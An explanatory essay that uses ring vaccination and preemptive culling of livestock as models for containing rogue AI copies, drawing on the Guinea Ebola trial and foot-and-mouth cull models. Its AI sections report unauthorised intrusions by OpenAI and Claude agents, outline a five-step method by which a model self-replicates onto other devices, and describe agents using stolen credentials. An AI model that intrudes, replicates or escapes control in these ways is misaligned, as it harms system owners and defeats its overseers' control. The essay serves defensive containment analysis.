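# Ring Vaccination and Preemptive Culling as Models for Containing Rogue AI Copies

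## What ring strategies and rogue AI copies are

A ring strategy contains an infectious disease by acting on the neighbours of a detected case, including those that look healthy. Doctors vaccinate in rings against some human diseases, and governments have slaughtered livestock in rings, most controversially in Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Something similar might work against AI systems that copy themselves from computer to computer. If investigators find a rogue copy, meaning an AI system running outside the control of the people responsible for it, they can wipe the server it is on. They must then decide what to do about nearby servers that seem healthy, whose owners have done nothing wrong but any of which may already hold another copy.

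Few published works apply ring strategies to AI directly. Epidemiologists have studied rings for decades, and computer scientists now run experiments on self-copying AI, but most of the comparison between disease outbreaks and AI copies is inference and should be treated as tentative.

### A small outbreak

In an invented example, a vet diagnoses a cattle disease on one farm. That farm is the *index case*, the detected infection around which officials draw their ring. Left alone, each infected farm spreads the disease to three others on average. This average is the *reproduction number*, or R. The outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1, because each generation of infections is then smaller than the last.

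Suppose that two of the three infections happen before anyone notices that the farm is infected, and one afterwards. Killing the herd on the day of diagnosis prevents only the last one, so R drops from 3 to 2 and the number of new cases still doubles every generation. If each infection causes more than one other, on average, before anyone detects it, dealing with detected cases alone cannot end the outbreak. Officials therefore also treat or remove a *ring*, which is a set of neighbours chosen for their link to the index case, such as a shared fence or milk lorry.

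In this outbreak the ring holds twelve farms. Two are infected but show no signs, ten are healthy, and nobody knows which are which. If officials kill only diagnosed herds, the two hidden infections lead to 124 more over the next five generations (4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64).

Officials can look for the hidden infections. Vets test all twelve herds and kill the two infected ones early. Suppose this cuts the time each infected herd can spread the disease to a quarter of what it was, so that it infects an average of 0.5 farms instead of two (R = 0.5). If vets do the same around every new case, the outbreak stops after about two more farms. This spares the healthy herds, but it requires a test that detects infection before signs appear.

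Officials can also protect the healthy neighbours. *Ring vaccination* means vaccinating the contacts of a case, and often the contacts of those contacts. In this example the vaccine does nothing for the two herds that already have the disease, and each of them would go on to infect two more farms before its own diagnosis. But say that three quarters of those farms lie inside a vaccinated ring, and that the vaccine takes effect in time and protects four herds in five. Then

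R = 2 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.8,

and with a fresh ring around each new case the outbreak fizzles out after about eight more farms.

Or they can kill all twelve herds in a *preemptive cull*, which means killing animals because they are at raised risk of infection, even though they aren't known to have it. This removes the two hidden infections without anyone having to identify them, and removing the healthy herds leaves nothing nearby to infect. If no infection has already escaped the ring, the outbreak ends that day.

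Including the two hidden infections, the search loses four herds, vaccination loses ten, and the cull loses twelve. This ranking means little because it depends on numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. If the vaccine protected three herds in five instead of four in five, R would be 1.1, the outbreak would keep growing, and the cull's losses would look small by comparison. A cull also removes both hidden infections and potential victims, so it is hard to tell afterwards which effect contained the outbreak.

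### Hosts, accounts and copies

The same options exist for computers, at least in theory. Investigators can scan the servers near a rogue copy for further copies. They can also harden the clean servers, making them more difficult to enter while they keep working, or shut them down.

An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training produces. *Inference* is computing the model's output from those weights, which takes memory and processing power. A *harness* is the software around the model that lets it run commands and so act as an *agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. A *host* is any physical or virtual computer on which a copy runs or could run. An *account* is an identity with permissions, such as an administrator's login or the key a program uses to buy access to a model over the internet. A *provider* is a company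 that rents out computers or sells access to models over the internet. A *neighbour* of a compromised host, account or provider is any other host, account or provider that a copy could reach from it.

A *rogue copy* is a running AI system, or a stored copy able to run, that operates outside the control of those responsible for it. Stored copies count because a file of weights on a forgotten disk can do harm once a program loads it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticizes the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. That criticism seems fair when applied to headlines. The definition used here avoids the problem because it depends only on whether the people responsible for the system control it, not on the system's motives.

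### Intrusion and replication

An AI agent can break into other people's computers while its model keeps running on its developer's machines and sends commands over the network. This is intrusion, whereas replication means that a working copy of the model ends up running somewhere else. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied replication for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They divide it into five steps, which a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, lists: the model finds a target, gains the right to run code there, transfers its weights and supporting code, starts inference on the new device, and tries to repeat the process from there.

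Intrusion covers only the first two steps. The comparison with disease depends on the last step, because R is the number of infections that each infection causes. If an agent breaks into fifty servers from one machine without copying itself to them, switching off that machine stops all fifty attacks. But it achieves almost nothing if each server now runs a copy that can break into others.

So when an AI breaks into other systems, its developer should shut it down at the source, and the victims then clean up their own systems. But the developer first has to notice the break-in. According to the timeline in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, six days after the end of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

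Some cases fall in between. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, concerns agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw and defined by small text files of around 50 kilobytes. An agent like this could copy its text to a new host and keep getting its inference from a commercial provider, so the weights never move. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a similar agent that steals people's credentials to use a provider's models. Such agents could spread from host to host, so R applies to them. But they all depend on the provider, which can cut them off by cancelling the accounts they use once it identifies them, though a lot can happen before then. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that used leaked credentials to make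 millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours before the credentials stopped working.

The headline finding in that article is different again. Google's analysts found an exposed server with a multi-agent system that compared web applications before and after a security patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it without human involvement. That is alarming, but the system was attacking from its operator's own server and on its operator's behalf. Such automation makes intrusions faster but does not make them spread by themselves.

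Containment also depends on where the weights can run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Anyone can download the weights of small open-weight models, and no company controls where they run. Zhou and Freeman see no central point at which to shut off a replicator built on one of these models. Shutting copies off at the source is better where possible, so a ring seems to be mainly a tool against copies that carry their own weights and run on other people's hardware.

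### The record up to late November 2026

OpenAI's agents intruded on Hugging Face without authorisation, and Claude models carried out four other unauthorised intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of those four, and Anthropic found the fourth in a later search. Replication has happened in controlled experiments. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports one example, and Clark describes another in *Import AI 467*, a prototype virus that runs its AI models on the machines it compromises. As of late November 2026, a search of press and laboratory reports finds no confirmed case of a rogue copy sustaining itself in the wild.

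"Sustaining itself" is a demanding condition. RepliBench, a suite of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting on those computers for long periods. A copy that can replicate onto new computers but can't persist on them will disappear even if no one intervenes.

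Public statements from people in the field fit the negative result. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, as saying in May that as far as he knew nobody had done this in the wild with locally run language models. In October, according to Centrum.cz, Anthropic conceded that it had not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists more ordinary explanations so far: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

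The lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence that large models aren't spreading, but weak evidence that small ones aren't. O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be conspicuous, so a large model spreading among monitored servers would probably have been noticed. Household devices get much less scrutiny. Centrum.cz, citing the security journalist Brian Krebs, reports that millions of cheap Android TV boxes already relay other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge. Even a lab checking its own records can be slow to find an intrusion. Anthropic found the fourth Claude intrusion, which dates from January 2026, only after a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

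### What corresponds to what

The pairings below rest on analogy, and the last column is a judgement about how far each one holds.

| Livestock disease | Rogue AI copy | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | Host | Fair, but bad when one copy runs in pieces on several hosts |
| Virus | Weights and harness, or a text file plus access to a provider's model | Bad: the size ranges from kilobytes to more than a terabyte |
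| Contact between farms | Credential or network route | Good for tracing, bad for distance, since a stolen password works from anywhere |
| Time from infection to diagnosis | Detection delay, the time from a copy's arrival on a host to its discovery | Good |
| Vaccine | Patch or changed password | Bad: it closes one way in, and the copy may find another |
| Preemptive cull | Shutdown of hosts at raised risk | Bad: the owner can reverse it, and a stored copy survives it |

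The comparison between farms and hosts is imperfect because a single AI copy can run across several hosts, and farms have no equivalent. In an experiment in the Anthropic study, no single TV box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), so the researchers spread it over fifteen boxes, as Nolan recounts, with each running a small piece. The fifteen boxes presumably count as one infection when calculating R, because they work only together. Removing one box might disable the whole copy, unless a spare holds the same piece.

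Large models are harder to copy, which mostly helps the defender. GLM-5.2, the large open-weight model that did best in Anthropic's replication test, takes up over a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It was too big for the test machines, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each of them. Strictly speaking, then, it did not copy itself. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". An agent made of 50 kilobytes of text avoids this problem but depends on someone else's model.

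Comparing a patch to a vaccine is probably the most misleading part of the analogy. A vaccine prepares an animal against the virus however it arrives, while a patch closes one security hole. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, to be able to figure out unfamiliar devices on its own, and the attack tools that Help Net Security describes already change tactics based on the target's responses. In the cattle example, the vaccine protected four in five herds in every ring. If a rogue copy can try a second way in when the first fails, the fraction protected could fall during the outbreak. In the cattle example, the outbreak became unstoppable when that fraction was three in five.

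Shutting down a server is less drastic than culling a herd, because the server can be restarted the next morning with its customers' data intact. But any rogue copy on its disk will also still be there. In the example, the cull made it unnecessary to know which two of the twelve farms had the disease. Shutting down twelve servers only stops any copies temporarily, so someone still has to search or wipe every disk before turning the machines back on.

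## How ring vaccination stops an outbreak

Ring vaccination makes people immune shortly before an infection would reach them. Health workers used it in the 1970s to help eradicate smallpox and now use it against Ebola. A 2015 trial in Guinea shows most clearly how it works in practice, because the trial teams had to specify every step in advance.

### From one case to the next ring

A ring starts when a laboratory confirms a case, called the index case. In Guinea, one team visited the patient's neighbourhood within a day or two and asked the community for permission to go ahead. A second team then listed the patient's contacts. In *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) counted as a contact anyone who had lived with the patient, exchanged visits with them after symptoms began, cared for them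 without protection or prepared their body for a funeral.

The team also listed the contacts of those contacts. These were the patient's neighbours, out to the nearest sensible boundary, plus the households of high-risk contacts who lived elsewhere. A ring followed social ties and could include a house or workplace far from the patient's home. A typical ring had about 80 people, and more than 80% of ring members were contacts of contacts.

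According to the trial's protocol, *The ring vaccination trial* (2015), the ring includes people who may never have met the patient because some contacts are already incubating the virus by the time a laboratory confirms a case. The vaccine may do nothing for these contacts, but they may not have passed the virus on yet. Vaccinating their families and neighbours at this point can make those people immune before the contacts become infectious. The inner tier may still produce a few cases, but with luck the outer tier produces none.

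The teams vaccinated everyone eligible who agreed, then made six follow-up visits over 84 days. If a ring member fell ill and tested positive, that person became a possible new index case. The teams drew a new ring if at least 60% of that person's contacts and contacts of contacts were outside the first ring. The designers chose 60% to make good use of field teams during a trial, so it isn't an estimate of the best threshold for disease control.

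The follow-up itself helps contain the outbreak, because health workers watching a ring can isolate new patients early. The protocol cites studies in which good tracing, isolation and monitoring worked as well as ring vaccination. So when a ring succeeds, it is hard to know how much the vaccine contributed.

### Why it suited smallpox

People with smallpox develop a conspicuous rash and do most of their infecting after it appears. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out how much this matters. In their model, control depends on R and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without any. Suppose that health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and that isolation prevents a fraction q of the transmission that would have followed. Then R falls to

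R × (1 − q × (1 − θ)).

If isolation is perfect, q is 1 and this reduces to R × θ. Isolation alone can therefore end an outbreak only if θ is below 1/R, which is not the case in the invented cattle outbreak.

Using data from a Nigerian outbreak, Fraser and colleagues estimated smallpox's R at between 4 and 10 and its θ at no more than 20%, counting the rash as the first symptom. If R is 4 and θ is 20%, perfect isolation reduces R to 0.8, but isolation that is 90% effective reduces it only to 1.12. If R is 10, even perfect isolation leaves it at 2. The visible rash therefore helped a great deal, but over much of the plausible range health workers also had to deal with patients' contacts.

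θ varies widely between diseases. Fraser and colleagues estimated that less than 11% of SARS transmission came before symptoms, compared with 30% to 50% for pandemic influenza. They concluded that SARS and smallpox were the easier diseases to control by isolation and tracing. COVID-19 looked difficult to control from the start. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early COVID-19 models, describes a model with R above 2.5 in which tracing and isolation worked only if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms.

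These calculations assume that isolation begins as soon as symptoms appear. Fraser and colleagues treat any delay as an increase in θ, because a patient who waits four days to see a doctor can infect others during that time as if symptoms had not yet started. The argument doesn't depend on biology, so it should also apply to rogue copies if detection takes the place of symptoms, although Fraser and colleagues don't make that inference. A rogue copy may show no visible signs, so θ could be very high.

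Smallpox also spread slowly. The time an outbreak takes to double is proportional to the generation time, the average gap between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Smallpox takes roughly twelve days to incubate, which gave vaccinators time to find people. Doctors generally hold that a dose within three or four days of exposure still prevents the disease or makes it milder, though the evidence comes from observing exposed people, not from randomised trials. If so, a smallpox ring could protect some of the inner tier as well as the outer one.

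*Modeling of Contact Tracing in Epidemic Populations Structured by Disease Age* (Huo, 2013) repeats the common belief that ring vaccination was the reason for smallpox's eradication, which probably gives it a little too much credit. The Guinea protocol cites simulations suggesting that rings can contain diseases with a fairly low R, such as Ebola, whose R is between 1 and 3. Smallpox's R of 4 to 10 is higher, but that range is for a population without immunity. By the 1970s, mass vaccination had already made many people immune, so smallpox was easier to contain with rings than its natural R suggests.

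### What the Guinea trial found

The Guinea trial compared rings vaccinated immediately with rings vaccinated 21 days later. The designers rejected a placebo because officials in Guinea and abroad objected to leaving people unprotected when a promising vaccine was available. Staff closed each ring's list of members before anyone knew which group the ring would join, so they couldn't add or drop people based on its assignment.

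The trial randomly assigned 51 rings to immediate vaccination and 47 to delayed vaccination, with about 4,500 people in each group. Each participant received a single dose of rVSV-ZEBOV, now called Ervebo. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues counted only cases that began at least ten days after a ring's assignment, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work.

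Among the 2,108 people who received the vaccine immediately, none developed Ebola from day ten on, compared with 16 of the 3,075 eligible people in the delayed rings. That gives an estimated efficacy of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.9% to 100%, so the data are also consistent with a vaccine that prevents about seven cases in ten.

This comparison may be biased because it sets people who accepted the vaccine against everyone eligible in the other group, including people who refused, and refusers may differ in how much risk they run. *Use of Ebola Vaccine*, the 2020 recommendations of the US vaccine advisory committee, relies on a stricter comparison with only those people in the delayed rings who had agreed to vaccination on the first day. Ten of those 1,429 people fell ill, and the interval becomes 63.5% to 100%, so excluding refusers makes little difference.

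The main analysis left out cases from the first ten days, when 20 eligible people in the immediate rings and 21 in the delayed rings fell ill. Eleven of those 20 had been vaccinated at once. This is consistent with the vaccine doing little for people who are already incubating the virus, and it supports the decision to vaccinate a second tier.

The trial provides much weaker evidence on whether rings contain outbreaks. Counting everyone in the rings, vaccinated or not, there were 10 late cases in the immediate group and 22 in the delayed group. The estimated reduction was 64.6%, but the confidence interval runs from −44.2% to 91.3%, so the strategy could have had no effect on the ring as a whole. The trial was too small to give a clear answer, and a third of eligible people in the immediate rings went unvaccinated. It is encouraging that no one in the immediate rings fell ill more than 21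 days after vaccination, but Ebola was already declining in Guinea, and new cases might have stopped anyway.

Health workers have since used ring vaccination outside trials. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access* describes its use in Guinea when Ebola reappeared in March 2016. In September 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo began vaccinating contacts and frontline workers in Kasai Province. Anews' *Ebola vaccination begins in DR Congos Kasai Province* (2025) reports that the first 400 doses came from a stockpile in Kinshasa and that an international vaccine body approved about 45,000 more. Having doses in the country helps a ring start quickly. But neither campaign had a comparison group of delayed rings, so they add little evidence about how well rings work.

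### How complete a ring has to be

An effective vaccine does nothing for people whom nobody finds. A simplified condition for ending an outbreak is

R × (1 − p × e × s) < 1,

where p is the share of transmission routes that the team traces, e is the vaccine's efficacy, and s is the share of traced people whom the team reaches in time.

Suppose that R = 3, p = 0.8 and e = 0.9. If the team reaches 70% of traced people in time, R falls to 3 × (1 − 0.504), or about 1.49, and the outbreak still grows. If it reaches 95%, R falls to about 0.95 and the outbreak slowly dies out. The break-even point is about 93%, which leaves little room for error. Poor tracing can also make containment impossible. If p were 0.7, R would still be 1.11 even if the team reached every traced person in time.

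Outbreaks are easier to contain when R is low. At R = 1.1, a ring only has to block about 9% of transmission. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* reports simulations of bird flu in people at that R, in which 40% of infections caused no symptoms and health workers traced only 40% of contacts. Tracing and self-isolation still cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10.

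The Guinea figures show roughly how these losses combine. There were 476 Ebola cases in Guinea during the trial, and the teams drew no ring around 281 of them, mostly because staff were still in training. In the immediate rings, about 47% of the people listed got the vaccine right away. Even if the vaccine worked perfectly and each ring contained every route out of its index case, p × e × s would be about 0.41 × 1 × 0.47, or 0.19. That would lower an R of 1.5 only to about 1.2. This is a rough calculation, not a result from the trial, and an established vaccination programme should do better than one still hiring and training staff. But it shows how an outbreak can keep growing even when the vaccine has no observed failures after day ten.

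Multiplying the three factors treats them as independent, which is a simplification because people who are hard to trace are often hard to reach in time as well. Fraser and colleagues' equations similarly treated isolating a patient and tracing that patient's contacts as separate events. In reality, health workers don't trace the contacts of a patient they never find, so the equations overstated what tracing could achieve whenever isolation was imperfect, sometimes substantially.

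An outbreak can also keep growing in one area when the average R is below 1. Suppose an outbreak is split equally between two districts that have little contact with each other. Vaccinators trace every route in one district and 60% in the other, so the average is still 0.8. With e = 0.9 and s = 0.95, R is about 0.44 in the first district and 1.46 in the second. The average R is still 0.95, but the outbreak keeps growing in the second district and can return to the first.

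However, ring vaccination is easier in tight-knit groups, where people's contacts also know each other. Eames and Keeling (2003), in *Contact tracing and disease control*, found a simple relationship between R and the amount of tracing needed to eradicate a disease, but these groups need less tracing than it predicts. This is presumably because a person whom one contact forgets to mention may be named by another.

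### When contacts go missing

Tracing fell behind in the Ebola outbreak that health officials detected in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026 because the virus was diagnosed late. According to KBC's *DRC Ebola outbreak*, local tests for the Zaire species of Ebola came back negative because the cause was a different species, Bundibugyo. Early symptoms such as fever and vomiting could have had many causes, and nosebleeds, which are more suggestive of Ebola, started only on the fifth day. By the time a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus, nobody knew how far it had spread.

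There was also no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo. Ervebo targets the Zaire species. *WHO experts recommend testing licensed Ebola vaccine against Bundibugyo virus in Congo* (Donmez, 2026) reports that it gave animals some protection against Bundibugyo, particularly against death, but whether it protects people is unknown. In August the World Health Organization (WHO) announced an allocation of 70,000 doses, with 20,000 for a trial and the rest for health and other frontline workers (Tasamba, 2026, *DR Congo to get 70,000 Ebola vaccines to contain outbreak*).

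That trial, Tumaini, began on 23 October and uses rings. Participants can get the vaccine one to 21 days after exposure. Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* describes the trial's aim as reducing severe illness and death, not preventing infection entirely, so even a good result might not show that rings slow the spread. In November, allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reported that four rings were in place, that two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo would join the trial once national authorities approved them, and that results should arrive in early 2027.

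Four rings are very few for an outbreak this large. *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026), a joint statement by the agencies leading the response, reports more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 15 November, with 400 to 500 new cases a week. Two thirds of confirmed deaths happened in the community, which the agencies take as a sign that they are still finding infections too late. Ring vaccination has barely started there, so the outbreak is not a failure of the method, but it does show the conditions under which a ring would struggle even with a good vaccine.

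Violence is one of those conditions. A recent armed attack on Cantine-Aloya killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, and responders lost track of more than 1,000 contacts and three confirmed patients. Both p and s in the formula collapsed there at the same time, and the three missing patients may each have started chains of infection that no contact list covers. A drug for exposed people would face the same obstacle, as WHO's experts noted about obeldesivir, an antiviral pill for contacts, in Africa Global Village's *Experts convened by WHO advise on candidate treatments and vaccines for Ebola*.

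Tracing also depends on people's willingness to be found. In May, a WHO official quoted by KBC warned that if responders used coercion, families would hide bodies and people with symptoms would stay away from hospitals. Coercion could leave health workers with a shorter and less accurate list of contacts.

The agencies report, however, that they halted rapid transmission in Mongbwalu, Butembo and several other early centres of the outbreak without an approved vaccine. They are assessing their own work, so this claim should be treated with some caution, but it fits the studies in which tracing and isolation did as well as ring vaccination. Meanwhile, the outbreak has reached 67 health zones in eight provinces. This mix of control in some places and growth in others looks much like the example of the two districts.

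### Contacts that nobody thinks to list

A team can trace every contact it knows about and still miss routes of transmission. A person with an airborne infection can leave infectious particles in a room that someone else breathes in after the first person has left, and neither would name the other as a contact. A rogue copy could presumably spread in a similar way by leaving a file in shared storage that another server opens a week later.

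Shahzamal (2019), in *Diffusion on dynamic contact networks with indirect transmission links*, simulated how such indirect links affect ring vaccination. The simulations used a network of about 364,000 people, based on the locations of users of the social app Momo in Beijing. Each simulation started with 500 infected people, and the ring was a chosen share of each infected person's neighbours in the network.

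When the disease could spread only between people who were in the same place at the same time, vaccinating 60% of neighbours kept outbreaks below 100 infections. Shahzamal then let it spread through indirect links too, but still chose whom to vaccinate from direct contacts alone. With 60% of neighbours vaccinated, the average outbreak reached about 1,000 infections. Getting back below 100 required vaccinating about 80%, and the number of people vaccinated rose from roughly 1,000 to 4,000.

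When indirect contacts were listed as well, about 1,000 vaccinations were enough to keep outbreaks below 1,000 infections. That target is looser than 100, so the three-quarters reduction in vaccinations may not be due entirely to better lists. Still, finding the right neighbours seems to take much less effort than vaccinating more of the wrong ones.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages. Shahzamal, Jurdak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Vaccination strategies on dynamic networks with indirect transmission links* that the average user appeared in the Momo data for only three or four days, so they filled the gaps by copying each person's contacts from other days. Vaccination in the simulation was also impossibly fast, since neighbours became fully immune on the day the person at the centre of the ring caught the disease, before any symptoms could have appeared.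 In Guinea, rings were drawn an average of about ten days after the index patient's first symptoms, and the vaccine then needed time to work. With delays like that, a real ring against the simulated disease would probably have to cover more than 80% of direct contacts, and might fail even if it covered all of them.

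## How preemptive culling works and how wide the ring should be

Unlike a vaccine, a preemptive cull takes effect at once, even in animals that are already infected. But it kills many of the animals officials are trying to protect, so they have to decide how many nearby animals to kill for each case they detect.

### Two effects of killing the neighbours

The more obvious effect of a cull is removing undetected infections, such as the two hidden ones in the invented cattle outbreak. Officials tend to justify culls this way. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, note that the British culls of 2001 were aimed at farms with undetected infection, and that killing healthy herds was never an explicit goal.

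A cull also reduces the number of susceptible animals. An infected farm can't infect a neighbour that has no animals left, so R falls locally, even if every culled herd was healthy. If an undetected infected farm just outside the ring has eight neighbours and a 20% chance of infecting each of them, its R is 1.6. Four of those neighbours lie inside the ring, and officials kill their herds, all of which are healthy. The hidden farm now has only four neighbours left to infect, so its R falls to 0.8. If the same holds for the farms it goes on to infect, the chain of infections dies out instead of growing.

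A low infection rate among the culled farms shows that the cull removed few hidden infections, but it doesn't measure the effect of thinning, so it doesn't by itself refute the policy. Tildesley and colleagues cite estimates that as few as several per cent of the farms culled preemptively in 2001 were infected, yet in their simulations the cull of neighbouring farms still reduced total losses.

A low infection rate doesn't show that the policy worked either. Thinning helps only if a remaining infected farm could infect the herds that officials kill. If the index case was the only infection in the area and its herd is already dead, killing neighbouring herds achieves nothing. Nobody can observe afterwards whether the dead herds would have been infected, so arguments about thinning depend heavily on models.

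### How many neighbours to kill

Matthews, Haydon and colleagues (2003), in *Neighbourhood control policies and the spread of infectious diseases*, modelled this trade-off. In their model, officials cull the infectious farms they discover and other farms that seem to be at higher risk. They can't tell which of the at-risk farms are infected, so a bigger cull removes more hidden infections but also more healthy herds. Losses are lowest at an intermediate size, because too small a cull prolongs the outbreak and loses more farms to it, while too large a cull kills herds that would have stayed healthy. Matthews and colleagues conclude that culling too much is safer than culling too little.

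Some simple arithmetic shows why. When R is below 1, a chain of infection has 1/(1 − R) cases on average, including the first, a formula that appears in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*. If officials kill n neighbours for every case, then each case costs 1 + n farms, and the average loss is

(1 + n) / (1 − R).

If culling a ring of four neighbours around each case reduces R to 0.6, the chain averages 2.5 cases and 12.5 lost farms, including the culled neighbours. Whether the ring reduces total losses depends on what R would have been without it. At an R of 0.9, the disease alone would have infected 10 farms on average, so the ring increases losses. At 0.98, it would have infected 50, so the ring saves 37.5. The break-even point is an R of 0.92, and early in an outbreak officials would struggle to tell 0.9 from 0.98.

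An outbreak is more dangerous when R starts above 1, because it may then keep growing until it runs out of farms. The table below uses two invented numbers: R is 1.5 without a ring, and each neighbour killed reduces it by a fifth of its current value.

| Neighbours killed per case | R | Average cases | Average farms lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | Can keep growing | Can keep growing |
| 2 | 0.96 | 25 | 75 |
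| 4 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 21.4 |

The best ring here covers six neighbouring farms. Culling ten instead raises losses by fewer than two farms, while culling only two raises them by more than sixty. Culling only one is worse still, because officials kill healthy herds and the outbreak can keep growing anyway.

This lopsidedness depends on the disease spreading well. If R were 0.5 without a ring, doing nothing would mean losing two farms on average, while culling a ring of ten would mean losing more than eleven. The advice to cull too much rather than too little therefore applies only to outbreaks that are growing or close to it. The calculation also ignores the overlap between rings, which matters in practice because a herd that falls in two rings can be culled only once.

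Averages can hide a small chance of disaster, which officials may care more about avoiding. *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease* therefore also calculates the risk that losses exceed a chosen limit. In its model of citrus greening, a bacterial disease, any cull radius between 32 and 90 metres kept the risk of losing more than 40% of the trees below 10%. A 90-metre circle covers about eight times the area of a 32-metre one, so this target leaves a lot of room for error in choosing the radius.

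For livestock, the best radius varies widely from place to place. It depends on R, how densely farms are packed, and the *dispersal kernel*, the function that describes how the chance of transmission falls with distance. Tildesley, House and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of spatial clustering on disease transmission and optimal control*, simulated foot-and-mouth outbreaks in British and American counties. The radius that minimised the number of farms losing livestock ranged from zero (no ring) to 5.5 kilometres. These figures aren't forecasts, because the researchers had to adjust the transmission rates for the American counties to make outbreaks take off there.

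Estimates of the best radius differ even for a single county. For Cumbria, in north-west England, the 2010 study gives 3.6 kilometres and the 2009 study gives 2 kilometres. One likely reason is that the 2010 simulations began with one infected farm, while the 2009 simulations assumed the disease had reached 19 more before anyone reported it.

Officials may not need a precise map of farms. Tildesley, House and colleagues also scattered the farms at random within each county, refitted the model to the same simulated epidemics, and used it to choose a radius. When they applied that radius to the true farm locations, at most about three extra farms were lost. Without the refitting, the model performed badly, and they would have chosen no ring for one Pennsylvania county where the best radius was 3.6 kilometres. Good data on how the outbreak is spreading seem to matter more here than exact locations.

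### Treating everyone, a ring, or no one

Instead of treating a ring, officials can treat the whole population or let the disease run its course. Kleczkowski, Oleś and colleagues compared these options in a 2012 paper that forms part of Oleś's 2014 thesis, *Searching for the optimal control strategy of epidemics spreading on different types of networks*.

Their simulated population has 40,000 individuals on a square grid, 40 of whom are infected at the start. An infected individual can infect its four nearest neighbours, both before and after it develops symptoms. Once it has symptoms, it may trigger treatment, after a random delay, for itself and for everyone within a chosen number of grid steps. Treatment can mean vaccination or culling, and it always works. The total cost is

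untreated cases + c × individuals treated,

where c is the cost of treating one individual divided by the cost of one untreated case. The researchers tried rings of every width and picked the cheapest.

When treatment is very cheap, the best policy is to treat everyone. In one example, a case costs £100 and a treatment costs a penny. Treating all 40,000 individuals costs £400, which is less than the £4,000 cost of the first 40 cases. When treatment is very expensive, the best policy is to do nothing. At £1,000 per treatment, treating everyone costs £40 million, while the disease costs only £4 million even if it infects the whole population.

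Between these extremes, a ring is cheapest over a surprisingly wide range of treatment costs. For a highly infectious disease that spread only between neighbours, a ring remained the best choice until treating one individual cost about ten times as much as one case. Such expensive treatment can be worthwhile because a well-placed ring stops the outbreak early and leaves most of the population untreated. This matters for culling, where Kleczkowski and colleagues expect c, the ratio of these two costs, to be around 1 or higher. For flu vaccination, they put it between about 0.02 and 0.34.

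The best ring is wider when infection spreads before symptoms appear. In the simulation just described, the best ring reached about six steps out and included 84 neighbours, even though each infected individual could only infect those one step away.

*Understanding disease control* (Oleś, Gudowska-Nowak and Kleczkowski, 2011) found that the width of the ring should be proportional to the size of the neighbourhood that an infected individual can reach directly. The width also depends strongly on how long detection and treatment take, but only weakly on how infectious the disease is. So when officials know little about a new disease, learning how far it spreads from each case and how long it goes undetected may be more useful than measuring its exact transmission rate.

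Maharaj and Kleczkowski (2012), in *Controlling epidemic spread by social distancing*, found something similar in a model with no culling or vaccination, where healthy people cut their contacts when they notice infection nearby. This worked best when the area people monitored was the same size as the area from which they could catch the disease, and particularly badly when the monitored area was smaller. Mild caution produced the worst outcome, because people gave up valuable contacts and the epidemic spread anyway. The ring of one neighbour in the table is a similar case.

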